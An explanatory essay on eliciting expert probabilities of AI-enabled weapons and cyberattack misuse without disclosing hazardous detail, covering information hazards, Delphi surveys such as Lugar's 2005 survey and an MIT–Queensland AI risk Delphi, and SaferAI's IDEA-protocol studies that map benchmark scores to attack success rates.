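# Eliciting expert probabilities of AI-enabled misuse without disclosing hazardous detail

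## Why asking experts about dangerous capabilities raises a disclosure problem

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for turning experts' knowledge into probabilities or probability distributions. Analysts use it when a decision requires a number that records of past cases cannot supply. It has a long history in nuclear safety and a shorter one in the study of terrorism. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to AI-enabled misuse, the use of AI systems to carry out cyberattacks or to make biological, chemical and other weapons. This creates a disclosure problem because specialists who can judge well how much an AI system would help an attacker often know things that would also help the attacker, and elicitation works by getting them to discuss and write down what they know.

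### From a test result to a probability

Suppose a developer tests a new model before release and finds that it gives much better help with laboratory work than its predecessor. The company must then decide whether to release the model, restrict access to it or hold it back until better safeguards exist. A government with the same test result must decide whether to step in. Both need to know how far the new capability raises the chance of a serious attack, which the test does not measure. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) gives the example of a study showing that an AI system enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to produce an influenza virus, and asks how much more likely this would make a major epidemic. The answer also depends on how many people would try, how many of them the authorities would stop, and whether an outbreak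 would keep spreading.

Some companies have written this unmeasured quantity into their own rules. Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 sets its biological threshold at help to attackers that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale" (discussed in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). Determining whether a model has crossed that threshold requires estimating the harm. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also commit to estimating systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code doesn't define those methods.

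To estimate the risk of an ordinary hazard, an analyst would start by counting past events. Insurers, for example, can check a model of flood risk against flood records. But bioterrorist attacks have been very rare, and the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Jackson and colleagues add that the near misses that might be used as evidence instead are poorly recorded.

Experiments close part of the gap. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with an AI system and how well others do it with, for instance, only the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), running such a study with weapons tasks, or publishing its results, risks violating national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers often test harmless substitutes instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments also keep much of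 the relevant data classified, especially data about states.

Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, turned to experts because scores on capability tests are imperfect proxies for risk. They found so few suitable people that they put the questions about AI's effect to human experts for only one of their attack scenarios. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, also warn that an expert may give too much weight to a recent and much-discussed failure. Experts are a substitute for data that nobody has, and relying heavily on them does not reduce an organisation's uncertainty.

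### What the experts estimate

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in total risk, that is due to AI. The two can differ a good deal. Anterola and colleagues write the expected annual harm from one kind of attack as a product:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They calculate it with and without AI and take the difference. With invented figures, ten attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, give an average of one successful attack per decade. If AI doubles the chance of success to 2% and draws in five more attempts a year, the average triples to three per decade. This method, called decomposition, splits a risk into factors that analysts estimate separately. It does not create evidence. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological risk, they concluded that the available evidence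 was too thin to support any numerical threshold.

Many of the questions concern capabilities that do not exist yet, so organisers ask for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume a stated event or test result has occurred. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That figure rose to 1.5% on the assumption that language models had reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Such a forecast can be checked only if the condition comes true.

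Organisers must then combine the answers, a step known as aggregation. They can use a formula or have the experts reach agreement. In the IDEA protocol, experts estimate, discuss and revise their estimates, which the organisers then average. In the Sheffield framework (SHELF), a small group agrees on one distribution. The choice of formula matters most when estimates are far apart. If three experts answer 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the median is 1% and the arithmetic mean is 3.7%.

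### Scoring forecasts, and the trouble with rare events

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about a fifth of the events they give a 20% probability occur. Likewise, their 90% intervals should contain the true value nine times in ten.

Calibration alone is a weak standard, since a forecaster can achieve it by repeating the long-run average every time. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards telling likely cases from unlikely ones. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that some AI system will pass a certain test by the end of the year, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it passes and 0.8² = 0.64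 if it fails. An answer of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 80% but states a probability *q* expects a score of 0.8(1 − *q*)² + 0.2*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − 0.8)² + 0.16 and is smallest when *q* is 0.8.

None of this helps much with an event that almost never happens. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, and suppose the true risk is the same every year. The probability of ten years without an epidemic is 0.997¹⁰, or about 97%, if the first forecaster is right, and 0.985¹⁰, or about 86%, if the second is. An observer who began by thinking them equally likely to be right would, after ten years without an epidemic, favour the lower figure by 53 to 47. Reaching odds of ten to one would take about 190 such years.

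The Brier score also barely separates the two forecasts. In a year without an epidemic, the 0.3% forecast scores 0.000009 and the 1.5% forecast scores 0.000225. Lower scores are better, so the 0.3% forecast does slightly better, even if the true risk is 1.5%. Yet the forecasts differ fivefold, and a government might well act on one and ignore the other. An epidemic would be stronger evidence, because it is five times as probable in any given year under the higher forecast, but the purpose of the estimate is to help prevent one. Organisers can instead score the same experts on related questions that resolve sooner, such as the result of a laboratory trial, or on seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. They must still judge how far skill on those questions carries over to the catastrophic one.

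Readers cannot check the experts' probabilities against outcomes, so they have to look at how the experts reached them. That requires publishing the experts' evidence and reasons, some of which are dangerous.

### Information hazards

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His catalogue is long and takes in trade secrets and spoilt endings. Three of his types bear on questions about weapons:

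- A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb.
- An idea hazard needs no such specification. The general idea of a fission bomb may be enough for a developer with the right skills, and proof that a thing is possible can encourage others to attempt it.
- An attention hazard can arise from facts that are already public. An attacker has countless ways of doing harm to choose from, and anyone who points to an especially potent one shortens the search.

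Attention hazards affect defenders most, because the more closely they focus on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary. An elicitation that ranks attack routes by likelihood creates this risk. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical cases. Japan inferred from the Geneva protocols' public repudiation of biological weapons that Western powers thought them useful, and developed its own. Al-Qaeda began a biological programme after American officials voiced alarm about bioterrorism.

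Secrecy can also do harm. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise, and a journal agreed to publish the work without the genetic sequence. This kept the sequence from attackers, but also from most of the groups that could have worked on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the strain, their results contradicted the first findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues take the case as a warning that too much caution can obstruct risk assessment itself. Late attempts to suppress a finding also draw attention to it, because they start a public dispute over whether it should have been published.

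Lewis and colleagues reject a simple scale from openness to secrecy and ask who would gain from a given disclosure. If the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, they probably know the information already or could rediscover it, so sharing it widely adds little risk. If the adversaries are many and unskilled, disclosing even an easily rediscovered fact may help them, because most would never find it alone. A single piece of information is also less hazardous the more of the other necessary pieces remain unknown, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. Lewis and colleagues advise researchers to decide how to handle disclosure before the work begins, and then to disclose in whatever way leaves bad actors at the greatest disadvantage, which may mean checking who gets access.

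The Meselson Center at RAND, an American research organisation, has since turned advice of this sort into a procedure. Under its *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, research teams assess a project when they propose it, while it is under way and at the end, and reviewers place it on a grid of probability against impact. Reviewers must therefore estimate the probability of misuse themselves, with the same shortage of past cases to draw on.

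### Where a study can leak

In an elicitation study, hazardous detail can escape through the briefing and questions, the discussion, the written rationales and the published numbers.

The experts need a common written description of the scenario. If the organisers split an attack into steps and ask for a probability for each, the questionnaire outlines the attack in order, even without technical terms. A question about outcomes alone, such as the annual chance of an epidemic above a certain size, reveals far less. Conditional forecasts fall somewhere in between, because the condition has to name a capability that the organisers consider dangerous.

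Discussion is harder to control because nobody can review it beforehand. When experts disagree, one might justify a low probability by describing an obstacle, and another might reply with a way around it. Each piece of information may be harmless alone, but by the puzzle test of Lewis and colleagues, the two together can be more hazardous than either one.

A rationale, meaning the written reasons an expert gives for an estimate, records any hazardous detail in a form that lasts and is easy to copy. Organisers have good reason to publish rationales, because without them outsiders cannot tell whether an estimate of 2% rests on evidence or on a guess. Removing the experts' names protects the experts but leaves the hazardous detail in the text.

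Probability estimates can reveal hazardous detail, even though they look safer than words. Suppose an attack has four steps, with success probabilities of 90%, 80%, 5% and 90%. The separate figures show that attackers are most likely to fail at the third step, which cannot be inferred from the product, about 3%. A second set of figures "with AI" would show whether a model helps there. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suggested that the structure of a risk model may often be more useful to share than its raw parameter values, which may be more sensitive. They favoured tiered disclosure, with general insights for a wide readership and the detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. But sharing the structure can also be harmful, as the step-by-step questionnaire shows.

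### Accuracy against secrecy

Organisers who take these leaks seriously will share restricted detail, meaning technical content that would help an attacker, only with named people. This may make the estimates less accurate. An expert who does not know why a step is hard may misjudge whether AI makes it easier, and a group that cannot discuss the obstacle cannot correct the mistake. But each additional person who sees the detail might pass it on, and the study could then add to the harm whose probability it was meant to estimate.

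Withholding hazardous detail from forecasters reduces accuracy only if that detail improves forecasts, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, predicted the results of a laboratory trial of AI assistance better than specialists in biosecurity or virology did. That was one trial, and predicting how novices will perform in a laboratory is different from predicting whether anyone will carry out an attack. If the finding holds more widely, organisers can restrict dangerous material to a handful of people with little loss of accuracy. If it does not, withholding the material will make forecasts less accurate, and because the events are rare, organisers may never learn by how much.

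## Delphi surveys that ask only about outcomes

Organisers can keep restricted detail out of an elicitation by asking only about outcomes, such as whether a biological attack will kill many people within ten years, and not about how anyone would carry out the attack. The usual format for such questions is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND devised in the 1950s.

### How a Delphi survey works

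In a Delphi survey the experts do not meet, and none of them learns who gave which answer. The survey runs in four steps:

1. The organisers send every expert the same questions. Each expert answers alone and may add reasons.
2. The organisers compile the answers and reasons, remove the names and send the results back to the whole panel.
3. Each expert compares their own answer with the group's, reads the reasons, and keeps or changes the estimate.
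4. The organisers repeat the feedback and revision until a stopping rule applies. They may have fixed the number of rounds in advance, or they may stop once answers hardly change or agreement passes a set level.

Suppose five experts put the chance of a major chemical attack at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. Their comments show that the fifth expert counted attacks by governments, while the others counted only attacks by terrorists. Once the organisers clarify the question, the fifth expert drops to 8%, so most of the gap came from different definitions rather than disagreement about risk. Feedback also lets experts learn from each other without deferring to the most senior person in the room. But they may still move towards the median just because it is the median, which would increase agreement without adding any knowledge.

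Delphi panels are often small. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, a biosecurity Delphi with experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, gives 8 to 20 people as a suitable panel size and notes that many participants drop out of Delphi studies. The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi.

### The Lugar survey of 2005

In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, chairman of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in non-proliferation and national security. Eighty-five replied, including former defence secretaries, diplomats and weapons inspectors. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) listed the respondents by name but did not reveal who had given which answer.

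Lugar sent only one mailing. The experts never saw the group's answers and could not revise their own, so the survey amounts to the first round of a Delphi. He chose people whose opinions he respected and did not claim to have run a scientific poll. He also had a stake in the subject because he co-founded the programme that paid to secure and destroy weapons in the former Soviet Union.

Lugar asked for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world". He also asked about a major biological or chemical terrorist attack "that inflicts numerous fatalities", and about a dirty bomb (an explosive that scatters radioactive material) affecting a major part of a city. The experts gave probabilities for the next five years and the next ten.

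| Type of attack | 5 years: mean | 5 years: median | 10 years: mean | 10 years: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 16.4% | 10% | 29.2% | 20% |
| Biological | 19.7% | 10% | 32.6% | 20% |
| Chemical | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% | 15% |
| Radiological | 27.1% | 25% | 39.8% | 40% |

Most of the means exceed the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Four experts were certain of a nuclear attack within ten years. Of the 80 who estimated the chance of a chemical attack over the same period, 14 said 5% or less and 14 said 60% or more.

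The ten-year period ended in early 2015 without a nuclear attack or a dirty bomb of the kind Lugar described. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. The only deaths were the five from the 2001 anthrax letters, which were sent before the survey.

The chemical question is harder to settle. Sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, but the United States and its allies blamed the Syrian government, and Lugar had asked about terrorists. Insurgents in Iraq set off vehicle bombs carrying chlorine in 2007, though the explosions seem to have caused most of the deaths. Neither counts on a strict reading, but an expert answering in 2005 might have had either kind of event in mind.

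Near the end of the five-year window, the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) observed that the world had so far avoided the worst cases and suggested that only a gruesome 2010 could bear out the estimates. That test is too strict, because a mean estimate of 29.2% for nuclear attack within ten years leaves a 71% chance of no attack. If a rival forecaster had said 3%, an observer who at first found the two forecasts equally credible would, after ten years without an attack, favour the rival by only 58 to 42.

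The four questions together provide stronger evidence than one alone. If the four kinds of attack were independent, the ten-year means would imply about a 20% chance of seeing none of them. A rival who had said 3% for each would have put that chance at 89%, and the observer would now favour the rival by about 82 to 18. But the attacks are not independent, as Lugar pointed out, so the absence of all four is weaker evidence than four independent tests would provide. It proves wrong only the experts who answered 100%.

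Lugar's questions about the spread of nuclear weapons were a harder test of the panel, because each expert had to give a number of countries. The median expert expected four new nuclear-armed states within ten years and six within twenty. North Korea, which held its first test in 2006, is the only country that could count as one. Only eight of 77 experts gave a ten-year answer below two, and three of 63 gave a twenty-year answer below two. The panel greatly overestimated the spread in both periods, but the periods overlap, so this is closer to one error than to two.

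Some critics had expected this overestimate. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) collects later uses of the survey, including a *Wall Street Journal* column by Carl Bialik, who argued that arms experts tend to overstate risk because greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. The experts' overestimate of how many states would build weapons is a reason to discount their other answers, though it does not prove that they also overestimated terrorist attacks.

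In December 2008, a US commission on weapons of mass destruction made a similar forecast: terrorists would more likely than not use such a weapon somewhere by the end of 2013. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* notes that the commission's report arguably did not substantiate this claim. On the strict reading, this forecast also failed, but its window lies inside Lugar's, so the same years without a qualifying attack count against both forecasts.

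Later writers also changed what the experts had said. Among the examples that Baxter and colleagues collected, a paper by Edieal Pinker presents the figures as probabilities of attacks on the United States, although Lugar had asked about the whole world. A government library's blog reported probabilities of 30% to 40% as a 30% to 40% *increase* in likelihood. Several accounts repeat a combined figure that Lugar had not asked the experts to estimate. He himself suggested that the risk of at least one attack of any kind was "as high as 50%" over five years and 70% over ten. He warned against calculating this risk by compounding the four answers, yet compounding the medians gives almost the same results, 48% and 67%. Righetti attributes the 50% to the experts.

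Researchers studying the costs of nuclear terrorism asked Lugar's office for the individual answers with the names removed, but the office refused, citing privacy. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the few experts who foresaw little proliferation also gave low probabilities of attack, which would have been some evidence of good judgement.

### The bioweapons Delphi of 2015

*Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015), published in *Science*, discussed a forthcoming analysis of whether certain research could yield a weapons agent and whether publishing it could make such weapons easier to develop. The paper argued that analysts would first have to determine how likely bioweapons were to threaten national security and how exposed legitimate research was to misuse.

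The people invited to take part in the study had responsibility for public policy on bioweapons, and the experts' opinions differed widely. Ars Technica headlined its article on the study "No one really knows how likely a bioterrorism attack is", and a blog reposted the article as *Risk* (2015).

No large bioterrorist attack is known to have occurred in the ten years after publication. That favours the experts who gave low estimates, but only slightly, for the same reason as with Lugar's panel. It is an even weaker test of the group, because a panel with very different opinions will include someone close to the truth whatever happens. Organisers can still score each member of an anonymous Delphi on other questions by keeping a private record of who answered what.

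*Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government* (Watson, Watson and colleagues, 2017) reports a second Delphi, on research into the dangers that particular biological agents pose. Watson and colleagues concluded that such research is necessary, but that experts need to discuss where to draw a "red line" around work that nobody should do. The method can therefore help organisers decide what to restrict, as well as supply probabilities.

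### The MIT and Queensland survey of AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a full Delphi on AI for an MIT and University of Queensland project. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Some nominated themselves through a public form. Only 12 worked in government and nine at leading AI companies, the two kinds of employer most likely to hold unpublished test results.

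The questionnaire covered 24 risks, and experts estimated severity only for risks in fields where they claimed expertise. For each of these, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. Harm counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level in any of ten areas. The top level included more than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, and, in less measurable areas, a global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state.

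Saeri and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three in advance. After the first round, they sent the panel charts of the answers, the experts' anonymized comments, and summaries of those comments. For ratings of who was vulnerable or responsible, they defined consensus as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median on a five-point scale, with most of them on the median itself. They set no consensus threshold for the probabilities and published averages instead.

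On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and organisations added no further AI-specific safeguards. They put the chance for the category of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm at 21.0%, or 12% assuming "pragmatic" safeguards. Saeri and colleagues do not conclude that at least one catastrophe is likely, because they did not ask the experts for that probability and the outcomes are probably correlated.

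The 95% interval around the panel's average of 21.0% runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. It expresses uncertainty about that average, and the experts' own opinions ranged much more widely. If all 84 experts who claimed this field answered, an interval of that width implies a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points, which is larger than the average. Since nobody can answer below zero, many experts must have given low figures while a minority gave very high ones. According to the report, experts differed sharply over how much probability to put on catastrophe.

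Some of that disagreement may come from experts interpreting the question differently. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the category ranges from states' autonomous weapons programmes to individuals misusing ordinary AI tools, and that experts may have imagined different paths to the same level of harm. One expert might think of cyberattacks costing $100 billion, and another of a pathogen that kills a million people. They could agree about both dangers and still give very different answers. The financial threshold was $10 billion in pilot tests, until participants pointed out that some current harms already exceed it.

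A comparison with a narrower question shows how much the wording could matter. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk* reports a median expert estimate of 0.3% for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, or about 1.5% over five years. The 21.0% is fourteen times as high. It covers many more kinds of event, but it is also a mean rather than a median and comes from different people. The published figures don't show how much each difference contributes.

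The 21.0% figure does not measure uplift either. The experts estimated harm from the use of AI, so an attack that would have happened without AI could count in full if the attackers used it.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel's estimates may be poorly calibrated, because they chose specialists in AI risk over forecasters with a proven record, and because people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. They describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe. The figures show which broad dangers worry this panel most, but 21.0% is not a measured frequency.

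### What outcome questions reveal

An attacker learns almost nothing from an estimated 21% probability of catastrophe by 2030. Organisers therefore do not need to vet the panel, can recruit hundreds of people, and can publish the answers for others to examine, as Saeri and colleagues did. Later methods in this field cannot be this open without more risk.

The danger lies in the questions and comments that accompany the probability estimates. Lugar also asked how terrorists would most likely obtain a nuclear weapon, and invited experts to name proliferation risks that others underrated. He published some of their replies, including one that created what Bostrom calls an attention hazard by naming a type of laboratory from which terrorists might steal pathogens.

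Saeri and colleagues circulated experts' comments within the panel and published a selection, favouring comments that were representative, distinct, clear and concrete. A concrete comment named a specific mechanism, actor, sector or example. Such detail makes a rationale more useful to readers, but in a survey about weapons, selecting for it also favours the comments that most need a security check. Organisers would have to check comments before sending them to the panel, because hundreds of people may have read them by the time of publication.

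Outcome questions do little to help a developer decide whether to release a model. Suppose tests show that the model gives better help with laboratory work but shows no improvement in hacking. The 21.0% estimate covers both, so the developer can't tell how much these results should change it. The developer also can't tell which safeguards the experts had in mind when they lowered the estimate to 12%, because the organisers described them only briefly and each expert could imagine a different set of policies.

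Splitting the category would have made the answers more useful, but the questionnaire was already long. Experts also had to rate the vulnerability of seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors of the economy, and Saeri and colleagues judged that finer categories would overburden them. For weapons, separate questions about each capability would also bring back the disclosure risk that broad questions avoid.

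## The IDEA protocol in SaferAI's studies of AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has looked for a way to ask how much a given level of hacking skill would help a criminal group, without describing the skill in detail. Its researchers name the hardest public hacking puzzle that a model can solve, then ask security experts how likely an attacker using that model would be to succeed. They collect the answers with the IDEA protocol, which Hemming and colleagues set out in a 2018 practical guide.

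### How the protocol works

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each expert studies the material alone and makes a first estimate, with reasons.
2. The experts look at one another's estimates and discuss them, usually with a facilitator.
3. Each expert makes a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates with a formula.

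Unlike in a classic Delphi, the experts talk to each other. They use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test each other's reasoning, but they do not have to agree at the end.

For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. Starting with the extremes makes experts think of reasons for a low and a high answer before they settle on one number. Experts also choose their own confidence level, which Hemming and colleagues recommend to reduce overconfidence.

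One expert may then be 60% confident in an interval and another 90% confident, so the organisers have to put the intervals on a common scale. Let *b* be the best estimate, *l* and *u* the lowest and highest plausible values, *c* the stated confidence and *c*\* the confidence level that the organisers want for everyone:

lower = *b* − (*b* − *l*) × *c*\*/*c*

upper = *b* + (*u* − *b*) × *c*\*/*c*

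Suppose an expert's best estimate is 30%, and the expert is 60% confident that the true value lies between 20% and 50%. To get an 80% interval, the organisers multiply the distance from the best estimate to each end of the range by 80/60. The 10 points below become 13.3 and the 20 points above become 26.7, so the interval runs from 16.7% to 56.7%.

This stretching is an approximation. If the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve, moving from 60% to 80% confidence would widen the interval by a factor of about 1.52, not 1.33. The formula can also produce impossible values when probabilities are small, as they often are in questions about misuse. For example, a best estimate of 5%, with a range of 1% to 20% and 50% confidence, gives a 90% interval that starts at −2.2%, which the organisers then have to cut off at zero.

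In the simplest form of aggregation, the organisers average the experts' best estimates, lower bounds and upper bounds separately, weighting every expert equally. Averaged bounds can conceal disagreement. If one expert's interval is 20% to 30% and another's is 70% to 80%, the average interval is 45% to 55%, which looks precise but contains no value that either expert thought plausible.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites Hanea and colleagues (2016) as evidence that discussion improves accuracy. SaferAI's questions have no known answers, so its studies can show how discussion changed the experts' estimates, but not whether the second-round estimates were more accurate.

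### The March 2025 pilot

Murray and colleagues tested the approach on one step of an imagined attack, in which a criminal group breaks into a large American company's systems to steal money or data or to demand a ransom. The experts estimated the chance that the group would successfully create and deploy malware. They had to assume that the group had completed the earlier steps and had full access to the AI model, so their estimates leave out the chance that the developer's safeguards would stop the group. Murray and colleagues told the experts that the chance of success without AI was 25%, an estimate by professional forecasters in another study.

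Murray and colleagues described the model's capability using Cybench, a public benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of 40 "capture the flag" puzzles. In each, the player looks for a piece of text hidden in a program or system built for the exercise. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, which gives a rough measure of difficulty. The researchers chose five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked experts to estimate the attacker's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest the model could solve.

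Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts in AI and cybersecurity, of whom 11 accepted and nine attended. Two had to leave after the first hour, and the other seven answered every question. They then excluded two experts' answers because conversations after the workshop confirmed that both experts had misread the question. The published table contains five complete sets of answers and two that stop after the second puzzle.

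The workshop took place online and lasted two hours. Murray and colleagues split the experts into two groups, placing colleagues from the same organisation in different groups. The experts had 15 minutes for each puzzle: seven and a half to read the notes and make an estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. The averages of their final answers, calculated from the published table, were:

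| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A | Group B | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

From these answers, Murray and colleagues concluded that models released in 2024, such as GPT-4o and o1, raised the attacker's chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that solves nearly all the puzzles in the benchmark, they gave a range of 40% to 65%.

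The experts disagreed more than that range suggests. For the hardest puzzle, their five final answers were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. The average was 58%, and the closest answers were about 12 percentage points above it.

The two groups had interpreted the puzzles differently. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve complex problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought that a puzzle isolates one technical problem, while real malware development involves many connected ones, and doubted that many criminals would know how to use a model well. One member of group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard a puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network.

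Discussion brought estimates closer together within each group, but not between the groups. On the four-hour puzzle, group A's first answers were 40%, 55% and 60%. After five minutes of discussion, they were 55%, 60% and 60%. Group B's answers went from 32% and 35% to 33% each. The gap between the two averages grew from 18 points to 25. Because the averages moved in opposite directions, at least one must have moved away from the truth, although group B's moved by only half a point.

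Discussion can also correct misunderstandings. On the easiest puzzle, one expert first answered 75%, while everyone else in the table answered between 25% and 35%. After the discussion, that expert went down to 30%. A change that large probably means the expert had misread the question at first.

With so few people, chance could account for much of the difference between the groups. But if all the experts had been in one group, they might have converged on a single answer, and readers wouldn't have known that another group could settle on a very different one. Splitting a panel lets organisers check, with little extra effort, how far a consensus depends on which experts are in the group.

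The experts also filled gaps in the question with different assumptions. They asked how good the company's defences were, how much time the attackers had, and whether the model could solve a puzzle every time or only once. Some felt inclined to raise their estimate with each new puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues concluded that the scenario needed more detail and that the experts needed more time.

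### Nine kinds of attack

SaferAI then extended the approach from one step to whole attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method. It decomposes the yearly damage from one kind of attack much as Anterola and colleagues do, but it separately estimates the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes, and it breaks down the chance of success by step of the attack. It also settles one of the pilot's open questions by specifying that a model "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten.

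They acknowledge that splitting has a drawback. Each expert may picture a different attack when estimating a narrow step, so the combined figures may describe an attack that couldn't happen. Asking about the overall risk avoids this problem but doesn't show where AI makes the difference.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which SaferAI published in December 2025, applies the method to nine kinds of attack, ranging from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state's best cyber unit. The researchers took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 broad tactics. They estimated what each factor would be without AI assistance from crime statistics, security companies' reports and past cases, and had a specialist review every model.

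In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues tested this review process by altering three of the 12 probabilities in one model, rewriting the supporting reasons to match, and sending the model to a security expert. He objected to all three altered values, and suggested 60% for one they had raised from 50% to 85%. But they had warned him that some values might be false, and the altered values were between 20 and 65 percentage points away from the originals. The test suggests that a reviewer who is looking for large errors can find them, but it provides little evidence about smaller errors or reviewers who have had no warning.

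SaferAI asked 43 security experts to estimate how AI would change the factors, and nine agreed. They worked on only one of the nine risk models, in which a criminal group of about ten people uses ransomware to lock a small business's files until the business pays. Language models simulating security experts supplied the estimates for the other eight.

Even one model was a lot of work for the human experts. It had ten factors, and the experts considered each at five levels of AI capability, making up to 50 estimates per round. Each estimate consisted of the four numbers that IDEA requires, plus written reasons. The researchers saved some work by leaving out any step that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. The experts made their first estimates in their own time, discussed them in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then revised them in their own time. In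 the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues put the commitment at up to a month of part-time work.

### Combining the estimates

The researchers combined the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. They first fitted a probability distribution to each expert's best estimate and interval for every factor. In the simulation, a computer repeated the same steps many times: it picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values to get a figure for yearly damage. Together, the results show how likely different levels of damage are, according to the panel's estimates.

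All the values in one repetition come from the same expert, which affects the result. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks a year with a 20% chance of success, and another expects 20 attacks with a 60% chance. They predict 20 and 12 successful attacks, an average of 16. Averaging each factor separately gives 60 attacks with a 40% chance of success, or 24 successful attacks, which is more than either expert predicts. The simulation also shows disagreement between experts. If they fall into two camps, the results form two clusters, which a simple average would merge.

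Damage has no natural upper limit, and here the top of an expert's range can matter as much as the best estimate. For such quantities the researchers used the PERT distribution, whose mean depends on its minimum *a*, most likely value *m* and maximum *b*:

mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6

If the most likely damage from an attack is $200,000, the minimum $100,000 and the maximum $1.5 million, the mean is $400,000, twice the most likely value. Lowering only the maximum, to $600,000, reduces the mean to $250,000.

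### What the December study found

In seven of the nine models, Barrett and colleagues found a higher risk with the AI systems available in late 2025 than without AI. The estimates rose further for a system that could solve every task in the benchmarks. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the models, and AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

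In the other two models, espionage and ransomware against a large company, the estimated risk fell. Barrett and colleagues say this is because the simulated experts expected current AI tools to hinder these attackers, and because they gave narrower and less lopsided intervals than in the estimates without AI. As the PERT example shows, a lower maximum can reduce the mean even when the most likely value stays the same, so part of the fall may come from the method rather than from AI.

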